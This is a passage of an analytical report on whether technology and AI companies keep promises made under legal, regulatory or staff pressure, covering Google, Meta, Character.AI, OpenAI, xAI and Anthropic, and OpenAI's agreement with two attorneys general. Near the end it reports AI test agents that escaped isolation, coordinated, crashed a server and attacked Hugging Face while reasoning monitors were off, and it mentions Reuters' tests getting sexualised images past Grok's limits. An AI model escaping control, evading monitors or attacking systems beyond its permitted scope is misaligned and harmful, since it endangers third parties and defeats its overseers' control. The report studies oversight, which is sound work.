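| INPO | Fear that another accident would end the industry | Industry inspectors, in private | The NRC, and insurers through their terms | Still running after 47 years |
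| Accord | Rana Plaza | Independent inspectors, in public | Brands against factories; unions against brands | Renewed three times |
| Alliance | Rana Plaza | Inspectors working for the companies' scheme | Brands against factories | Closed in 2018 |
| Frank Statement | News about cancer | Nobody outside the industry | Nobody, until a racketeering suit | Fraud for five decades, according to the court |
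| Facebook's 2012 order | FTC charges | An auditor, who missed the problem | The FTC | Allegedly broken in four months, penalised after seven years |

INPO's inspectors examined the reactors themselves, and the Accord's inspectors examined the buildings. PwC, which was judging a company's privacy controls, apparently relied a good deal on what the company told it. Responsible Care's outside auditors may have had the same weakness.

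After a bad finding, a company could also quickly lose something it needed. A factory could lose its customers, and a utility could lose its insurance or have its reactor shut down. Facebook's penalty was far larger in dollars, but it came seven years after the first alleged breach, and the company had earned money from the data in the meantime.

The reforms that lasted also had someone whose ongoing job was to see that the promise was kept. Public anger over Rana Plaza faded, but unions still held half the votes on the Accord's committee when the first agreement ran out, and they wanted another. INPO has always had a permanent regulator, the NRC, behind it. When a monitor's term ends, by contrast, nobody takes over the work.

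The list leaves out legal force and publicity, although both helped the Accord. INPO's reforms lasted even though it is voluntary, while Facebook's lapsed under a binding order. INPO also keeps its reports secret, so it seems to be enough that the findings reach someone who can act on them, although outsiders have little reason to trust a secret system.

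## What happened after AI and technology companies changed course under pressure?

The nuclear and garment industries kept their promises where someone continued to check and could punish a breach quickly. Most promises by technology companies have had neither continued checks nor quick penalties. This section covers six of them, from a pledge Google made in 2018 to limits xAI placed on its chatbot in January 2026.

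### Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons

In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. TechSpot reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens of resignations. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles days later, on 7 June.

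Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. The others were surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google also said that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue, so it had never promised to leave military work altogether.

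Google called the principles "concrete standards" and said they were consistent with its founders' letter of 2004. It did not mention Maven or the protest. Google's account has some support, because AP reported at the time that the company had been working on policies for these questions for years. The protest may mainly have determined when Google finished them and how firmly it ruled out weapons.

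No law required the pledge, and no regulator, customer or court could enforce it. Only Google's own staff had shown that they could make the company face consequences for breaking it.

#### The removal in 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Fortune (2025) reported that the list of things Google would not build had been removed, which Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the update, does not mention. The company cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead in AI. It still promised to respect international law and human rights, and to check that a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, but its own judgement in each case had replaced a fixed prohibition.

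In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, defended the change. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. He argued that circumstances had changed, because many organisations now had capable models and democratic values were under threat. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

The first of those reasons fits the 2018 text badly. Google had said it would consider whether a technology was unique or generally available, but only when weighing uses it had not already ruled out. The ban on weapons had no exception for technology that other companies also sold.

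A former DeepMind researcher writing in Transformer objected that Hassabis could not announce new principles and also say that nothing had changed about them. Hassabis could reply that people with the same values can reach a different rule when circumstances change. But Google had presented the ban as a product of its values and left out the protest. If the values stayed the same, readers need another explanation for why the ban came and went, and the protest is an obvious candidate. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the change a broken promise.

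#### The Pentagon contract of 2026

The Next Web reported that in late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse such terms. The letter later drew about 1,000 signatures, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

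The contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Decoder reports that the contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful government operations. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

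In July, US senator Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had published almost nothing about its terms with Google and seven other companies. Outsiders therefore depend on leaked wording and lawyers' readings of it.

It is unclear whether the 2018 pledge would have prevented this contract. Google could have argued that the pledge did not apply because Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Critics would have pointed to the word "implementation", because a model that helps to choose targets is arguably being used to injure people. Google did not need to make its argument because it had withdrawn the pledge 14 months before the contract.

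Some restraint about weapons also appears to have outlived the pledge. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

#### Why the staff could not stop it again

The people who had forced the pledge had less power by 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had responded to that revolt by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She also thought layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some employees did not know about the 2026 letter because Google had said nothing about the deal internally.

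Meanwhile, the government was pressing in the opposite direction. After Anthropic refused "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Google had removed its pledge a year earlier, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain the removal, though it may help explain why Google accepted weak terms.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes sending Hassabis alternative contract terms that military-law experts had praised. Hassabis passed them to policy staff, but this had no effect before Google signed. This is only Turner's side of the story. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over Google's military contracts. Her complaints included Project Nimbus, a contract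 to supply AI tools to Israel's military. Google (2026) says that its AI Principles, as updated in 2025, still guide its work.

### Meta's shutdown of face recognition on Facebook

Facebook used to scan uploaded photos, recognise the people in them and suggest their names as tags. In 2015, users in Illinois sued under a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, such as scans of faces. Facebook argued for years that the users had suffered no real injury. It lost that argument in the trial court and on appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

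Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021) that he had rejected the first proposed settlement, partly because it did not appear to require Facebook to change its conduct in any meaningful way. Facebook then added $100 million, bringing the total to $650 million, and agreed to turn off face recognition for everyone who had not chosen it. It also agreed to delete the face templates (numerical descriptions the software uses to find matches) of Illinois class members who did not give express consent. A Facebook manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

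Donato approved the settlement on 26 February 2021. According to JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021), Facebook had already made the feature opt-in in 2019, in response to the lawsuit and other privacy concerns.

In November 2021, the company, by then called Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's templates (Pesenti, 2021, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*). This went much further than the settlement, which would have let Meta keep recognising the more than a third of Facebook's daily users who had opted in.

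Pesenti, a Meta vice-president, attributed the decision to shut the system down to "growing societal concerns" and to regulators' failure to provide clear rules. He did not mention the lawsuit or the $650 million. Still, a company that does more than a court requires has some claim to be acting by choice. The strongest objection is that Meta still had reason to fear lawsuits from other states. Texas sued it over the same feature in February 2022 and settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Shutting the system down limited the damage from future lawsuits, so Meta may have given up less than it seemed to by going beyond what the court required.

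#### What Meta left itself free to do

Meta did not promise to give up face recognition. Pesenti described "a company-wide move away from this kind of broad identification" towards narrower uses, such as unlocking an account or verifying someone's identity. He said that Meta would keep exploring recognition that runs on a person's own device, and promised that the company would be public about the intended use of any future system.

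A court could enforce the settlement, but its terms were narrower than Pesenti's announcement. Nobody could enforce the rest of the announcement, although biometric laws such as the one in Illinois still applied to anything Meta built next.

In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, which would let people wearing its smart glasses identify others. Staff had been discussing since early 2025 how to release a feature with "safety and privacy risks", according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, which carries the story. An internal document from May 2025 favoured launching in a turbulent political period, when civil society groups that might attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

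That sentence is unusually good evidence about motive because Meta did not write it for the public. Its writers expected opposition and planned around it, and they did not suggest that society's concerns had eased since 2021. But it comes from one document by one division, and Meta did not follow that document's plan to show the feature first at a conference for blind people in 2025.

Privacy groups and senators reacted quickly to Meta's facial recognition plan. EPIC (2026) asked state enforcers and the Federal Trade Commission, which already had Meta under a privacy order, to stop it. Senator Markey's office published a letter reminding Meta that it had abandoned the technology in 2021 over ethical concerns. Senators Wyden and Merkley asked whether people caught on camera could have their biometric data deleted, and asked for an answer by 6 April (Senator Merkley's office, *Wyden, Merkley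 Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*).

In June, WIRED found code for a face-recognition feature in the live companion app for Meta's smart glasses. According to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026), which summarised the investigation, Meta had added core components as early as January, but the feature did not appear to be switched on, and the company said it was only exploring the technology. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) reported that Meta removed the code within days. The software had reached 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026).

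Meta seems to have kept its promise about Facebook photos. The glasses are harder to reconcile with the 2021 announcement, since naming strangers in the street is about the broadest form of identification. Putting the code on people's phones without telling them also fits poorly with the promise to be public about future uses. But Meta removed the code without having released the feature, and the episode suggests that journalists and senators can still make it hesitate.

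### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of these characters, died by suicide. The company announced new safety measures at about the same time. In December, two Texas families sued, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers and said parental controls would follow.

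These first measures do not seem to have worked well. In September 2025, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative published a test in which adult researchers used accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, about one every four and a half minutes. The campaigners decided what counted as harmful, so the exact rate is open to argument, but it is still far higher than parents would expect from a service with special protections for teenagers.

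On 29 October 2025, the company made a simpler promise, that by 25 November nobody under 18 would be able to hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of these conversations a day. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company also said it would check users' ages and fund a nonprofit safety laboratory.

The company was fairly candid about the pressure it was under. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, though it did not feature the lawsuits prominently. It also described the ban as more conservative than its competitors' policies. The day before the announcement, US senators had introduced a bill to forbid AI companions for minors.

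A ban is easier to check than a promise to make conversations safer, because a tester can see whether a child's account is still able to chat. Its weak point is the age check, since a 15-year-old who passes as an adult gets the adult service. The company also gave up relatively little. Character.AI's chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of its users, and each had become a legal risk. The ban is therefore weak evidence of the company's conscience, but a company is less tempted to reverse a promise that requires little sacrifice.

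In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the families could enforce the ban. A California law that took effect the same month requires companies that operate companion chatbots to follow certain rules when they know a user is a minor, including reminding the user that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. But the law does not forbid open-ended chat, so Character.AI could reopen it to teenagers and still comply.

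### OpenAI's parental controls and age checks

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a post about users in crisis that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

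A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, describing them as part of work already under way. On 16 September, the day Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would build a system to estimate users' ages. When unsure, the system would give the user the version of ChatGPT meant for minors.

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September, meeting its deadline. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory and voice. OpenAI may also alert parents if it detects signs of acute distress. The age-estimating system followed in January 2026.

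OpenAI may well have been working on these reforms before August, but it had offered ChatGPT to teenagers for more than two years without such controls, then delivered them about five weeks after a lawsuit. The lawsuit probably did more than move the release by a few days.

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tested the controls in October 2025 and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. The controls may still help families whose children do not try to avoid them, but a teenager who wants to talk about suicide in secret is the most likely to try. Age estimation should partly solve this problem, because it is based on how someone uses an account and does not depend on a parent.

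The company soon discussed loosening other restrictions. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that it could now safely relax the limits for most users. He said that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, but OpenAI missed that date. Because the plan concerned adults, it did not reverse the promise to teenagers, but it made that promise depend more heavily on age checks. The system would give a less restricted product than before to any child it mistook for an adult, and adults would have reason to complain if it treated them as children.

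The Raines' lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to keep its parental controls while the case lasts. OpenAI has denied in court that it caused Adam's death and argued that he misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also gained some influence over OpenAI's safety decisions when it restructured in October 2025. But no published order requires OpenAI to keep any particular parental control.

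### xAI's limits on sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found they could ask Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many sexualised images of women, and some of children, in public replies.

On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics took as an attempt to sell the feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. Later that day, X promised that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

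X said that it remained committed to a safe platform and had no tolerance for non-consensual nudity. It was claiming a long-held value days after Grok had produced such images, so this is the clearest attempt at legitimacy laundering among the six promises. The statement persuaded few people, partly because Elon Musk, who controls the company, was accusing the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X. X's promise to block images only where they were illegal also showed that it was following the law rather than its own values.

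Reuters tested the promise. Nine of its reporters uploaded pictures of themselves and colleagues to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the days after the announcement, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round at the end of January. Competing chatbots refused the same or similar requests.

The second figure may not mean that Grok improved, because the samples are small and the difference of 14 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 17. Reporters used the chatbot directly, whereas much of the public anger was about images that Grok posted on X. xAI may have kept its promise better on X, where everybody could see the results.

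Regulators have more power here than in any of the other cases. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission, which opened its own case on 26 January, can fine one up to 6%. xAI's announcement alone did not stop the images, so what the investigations add to its promise depends on whether regulators repeat tests like Reuters'.

### Anthropic's settlement with authors

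Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries while developing its Claude models, and in 2024 three authors sued. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, so Anthropic did not need the authors' permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

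That put Anthropic under extreme pressure. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, and the case covered about 480,000 works, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. In August the two sides announced a settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup at first refused to approve the deal because he wanted a clearer list of works and a better claims procedure. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September.

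Anthropic did not claim a change of heart when it publicly explained the settlement. A company lawyer emphasised that the court had found its approach to training to be fair use, and said that the settlement would resolve the "remaining legacy claims". She added that Anthropic remained committed to developing safe AI. That remark seeks a little credit for an unrelated subject, but the statement accurately described the settlement as a way to end a lawsuit, and an author reading it would not conclude that Anthropic had paid out of respect for authors. However, it omitted the judge's ruling against Anthropic on the pirated library, which a reader could therefore miss.

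This is the easiest of the six promises to enforce and the narrowest. A court supervises the money, which Anthropic agreed to pay in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, two years after preliminary approval. But Anthropic did not promise to stop training on books, to ask permission or to publish a list of what it uses. The authors gave up only their claims about past conduct, so they are protected by the threat of another lawsuit if the company returns to pirate libraries, not by how Anthropic describes itself.

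### Which promises lasted?

| Promise | Main pressure | Who could enforce it | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018) | Staff protest | Nobody outside Google | Pledge removed in February 2025; classified Pentagon contract in April 2026 | Reversed |
| Meta: no face recognition on Facebook (2021) | Biometric lawsuit | A court, for the settlement's narrower terms | Code for smart glasses found and removed in June 2026 | Apparently held on Facebook; in doubt elsewhere |
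| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors (2025) | Families' lawsuits, regulators, a Senate bill | No public order; state law sets weaker rules | Ban due by November 2025; lawsuits settled in January 2026 | Too recent |
| OpenAI: parental controls and age checks (2025) | The Raine lawsuit | No order for particular controls | Controls easily avoided in October 2025; age checks added in January 2026 | Delivered; too recent to say if they will last |
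| xAI: limits on Grok's images (2026) | Regulators in several countries | Ofcom, the European Commission, US states | Grok still complied with 67% of test requests in late January 2026 | Broken at first; too recent since |
| Anthropic: pay authors and destroy pirated books (2025) | A copyright lawsuit | A federal court | Payments scheduled until September 2027 | Binding; not yet complete |

Only Google withdrew its promise outright, six years and eight months after making it. Its weapons pledge was still intact in 2019, when it was as old as Character.AI's ban was in late 2026. Meta's staff were planning to bring back face recognition about three and a half years after the company shut it down. The promises from 2025 and 2026 are too recent to have faced a similar change in politics, competition or management, so they could still be reversed.

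The two older promises also suggest that companies keep the specific parts of a commitment longer than the general parts. Meta deleted the templates, a task it could finish, but its "move away" from identifying people had no end date or definition. Anthropic's settlement consists almost entirely of tasks it can finish.

Like the famous cases from other industries, these six probably make such promises look less reliable than they are, because reversals get more news coverage than kept promises. For example, Google's withdrawal from the drone contest became public on the day of its Pentagon deal but received much less attention.

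## What has OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general achieved?

OpenAI promised to keep its nonprofit parent in control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that promise a condition of letting the company reorganise. Google, by contrast, could drop its weapons pledge because nobody outside the company had a say in it. OpenAI's is also the AI case with the fullest record, because the company announced its original plan publicly, California published the agreement, and outsiders have had a year to compare its terms with the company's conduct.

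### The plan and the reversal

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit ran the subsidiary and had a right to all profits above a cap on investors' returns.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition campaigning to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, concluded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more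 power than any other minority shareholder.

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California was also investigating, and in April 2025 more than 50 organisations petitioned him to halt the conversion. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* estimated that up to $300 billion in assets was at stake.

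On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. It said it "made the decision" after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general.

#### Was this legitimacy laundering?

The pressure almost certainly caused the change. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the new plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials like to take credit, so that account isn't neutral either. But the December plan shows what OpenAI wanted five months earlier, and nothing else known from the months between would explain such a large retreat. Elon Musk was also suing over the conversion, but the officials were the ones whose objection could have stopped it.

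The presentation is harder to judge. OpenAI named the officials, whereas Google didn't mention the protest over Project Maven. But OpenAI left out that the officials could go to court to block the deal, and a reader who didn't know this might take them for advisers the company had chosen to consult. That comes close to describing the pressure only as a helpful conversation.

Ten days later, OpenAI answered the petition in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). OpenAI praised the work of civic leaders but said the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its "ongoing commitment" to its founding principles. "Ongoing" is an odd word, because it leaves out the period when OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control, which it had proposed five months earlier.

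The word "control" may have misled people more than anything OpenAI left out about the officials. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the business. Afterwards, it would have a special say over safety and appoint the directors of a company that managed itself. Someone who read only that the nonprofit would stay in control could easily have missed that it would have less power.

OpenAI probably gained little unearned trust from its critics. A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain sent a letter with its remaining objections. The accusation of legitimacy laundering therefore fits the announcement only in part. The change was forced and OpenAI's account of it was incomplete, but the account was not false, and the people following most closely stayed wary.

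### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and California Attorney General Bonta's office signed a six-page memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Delaware announced its own conditions the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in all.

Several of the "whereas" clauses that open the memorandum read like publicity for OpenAI, even though the company negotiated the text with a regulator. They describe OpenAI as "excited to have the opportunity" to deepen its commitment to California and as a source of jobs and tax revenue.

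#### Control and the board

The nonprofit holds special Class N shares in the new company. As long as it keeps them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell most of its assets. But the nonprofit's board can give up the shares. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although Not For Private Gain notes that they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

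A majority of the company's board must be independent directors, who can't be employees or managers or have relationships that could compromise their judgement. The board decides whether a relationship is compromising.

The nonprofit's board and the company's board had almost the same members, so mostly the same people ran the company and supervised it. The memorandum required that, within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the safety committee's chair sit only on the nonprofit's board. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties.

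#### Safety

Under the agreement's most unusual term, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would balance the two.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require extra precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director. A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions.

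Outsiders can't tell exactly how far that right extends. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it, and the committee's powers also rest on an unpublished board resolution from September 2024. Another clause commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Almost any measure would satisfy that clause, as with the Responsible Care pollution code.

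#### Information, notice and breach

OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The state can hire experts to examine these proposals at the nonprofit's expense.

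The memorandum has no end date and neither side can end it alone, so it is more durable than most settlements, which expire. But it sets no penalty for a breach. Facebook's 2012 order specified a fine for each breach, whereas here the parties agreed only to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. A judge would have to decide the consequences of a breach. The obvious remedy is an order to do what OpenAI had already promised, but that might come too late if the breach concerned a model already in use.

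Bonta kept some leverage. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI having told him everything material, and he reserved his other legal powers. He could in theory withdraw his consent if the company had hidden something, but it would be very hard to undo the restructuring after investors had put money into the new company.

Delaware's conditions largely match California's. They include the nonprofit's power over directors, the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety decisions, and the committee's power to halt releases. Jennings also secured the nonprofit's access to the company's research, models and staff, and advance notice of significant governance changes. Her board condition is simpler, requiring at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board.

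### The first year

Two groups of campaigners have published assessments of OpenAI's compliance. Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each term of the agreement in early September. Its five signatories work for two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They want stricter control of OpenAI, but they marked several terms as met and said where they were only presuming compliance. This makes their account more useful than a list of complaints.

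The *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the agreement's first anniversary, is an advocacy document that grades the company by subject. It says that expecting OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit was unrealistic. It refers to "our" May 2026 letter to Bonta, which suggests that the author is EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian groups that delivered a letter asking him to revisit the agreement. Some of its claims hold up better than others, so each needs checking.

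#### Who sits on the boards

In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both of its boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

The Report Card dates the appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to 9 September, seven weeks before the anniversary of the restructuring (the Report Card says about six). Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board, which left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors on both boards. The Report Card accurately calls this the bare minimum. It also suggests that the timing was a public relations move, because the attack on Hugging Face had become news in July.

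A deadline explains the timing equally well. The agreement is the most likely reason OpenAI filled a nonprofit-only seat at all, but it did not require the company to choose someone with a background in AI safety. The attack may have influenced that choice, in which case the agreement and the scandal together led to a better director than either would have alone.

It is not entirely clear whether the appointment met California's wording. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means current in October 2025, OpenAI had to move an existing director off the company's board, not add a newcomer. Delaware's version doesn't include the word, and even the Report Card accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The stricter reading would have done more to separate the boards, because it would have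 reduced the number of directors who sit on both.

The Report Card also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders hold stakes, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Citing filings in Musk's lawsuit, it counts roughly nine companies doing business with OpenAI in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in total. Such deals aren't necessarily bad for OpenAI, but they show why it matters that the board, and not an outsider, decides whether its own members are independent.

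#### The mission and the safety teams

The Report Card accuses OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission statement, citing a February 2026 Fortune article. Not For Private Gain marks the term on the mission as met because OpenAI had announced no change since the restructuring. These accounts are compatible because the Report Card dates the rewording to the time of the restructuring, and the memorandum protects the mission only as it stood in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation then. The rewording is a fair reason to ask about OpenAI's priorities, but weak evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

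The mission's wording still matters because directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. If it mentions only benefit to humanity, they have more room to argue that releasing a model quickly is the safe choice.

The Report Card says in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, and in another that it did so over roughly two years. The longer period is right, because the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both closed in 2024, before the agreement existed. Only Mission Alignment and Preparedness could have closed since. The Report Card's source for all four closures is a careers website. Not For Private Gain reports considerable turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, and the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company disclosed the attack. None of this would breach the memorandum, which protects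 a committee of directors but no team of employees.

#### Whether the committee used its power

The best evidence that the agreement provides real protection is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the safety committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

It is less clear that the agreement deserves the credit. The committee already had these powers in September 2024, and Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows when or why it used them. The delays may have come before the restructuring. The attorneys general did stop OpenAI from removing the committee, which the December plan would have allowed.

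The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive, and made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee lacked staff, it was apparently because the nonprofit had not insisted on them.

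Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave an idea of why in the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was only about research, so his answer is limited evidence. But it resembles the division of labour in the December 2024 plan, which the attorneys general had rejected.

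### The attack on Hugging Face

The agreement's first serious test came in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well unreleased models could attack computer systems. The company ran about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents began exchanging messages on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed within the month but did not grasp the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later.

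About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. They ran code on the company's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. OpenAI's monitors for reading models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

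Warnings look clearer afterwards, and the staff who let the tests continue had no precedent for what followed. Similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta suggest that OpenAI's unusual structure did not create the problem. Still, OpenAI's own account includes several points at which a cautious manager would have stopped the tests.

The nonprofit had kept a say over these decisions. The committee's best-known power, halting a release, didn't apply because nothing was being released. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require precautions during development. To use this power, it would have had to know about the messages in May or the crash in July, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told it. Afterwards, the company put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation.

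Because of the attack, Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission. That seems about right. Proving a breach would require showing that directors weighed money against safety, and the decision may never have reached them. The rule doesn't help much with decisions that engineers make without the board.

### California's lawsuit

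On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). That month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

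California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, that was supposed to supervise its safety decisions on the public's behalf. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about safety. He says the company assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in a place it had reason to know was insecure. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies and that its agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases holding health information.

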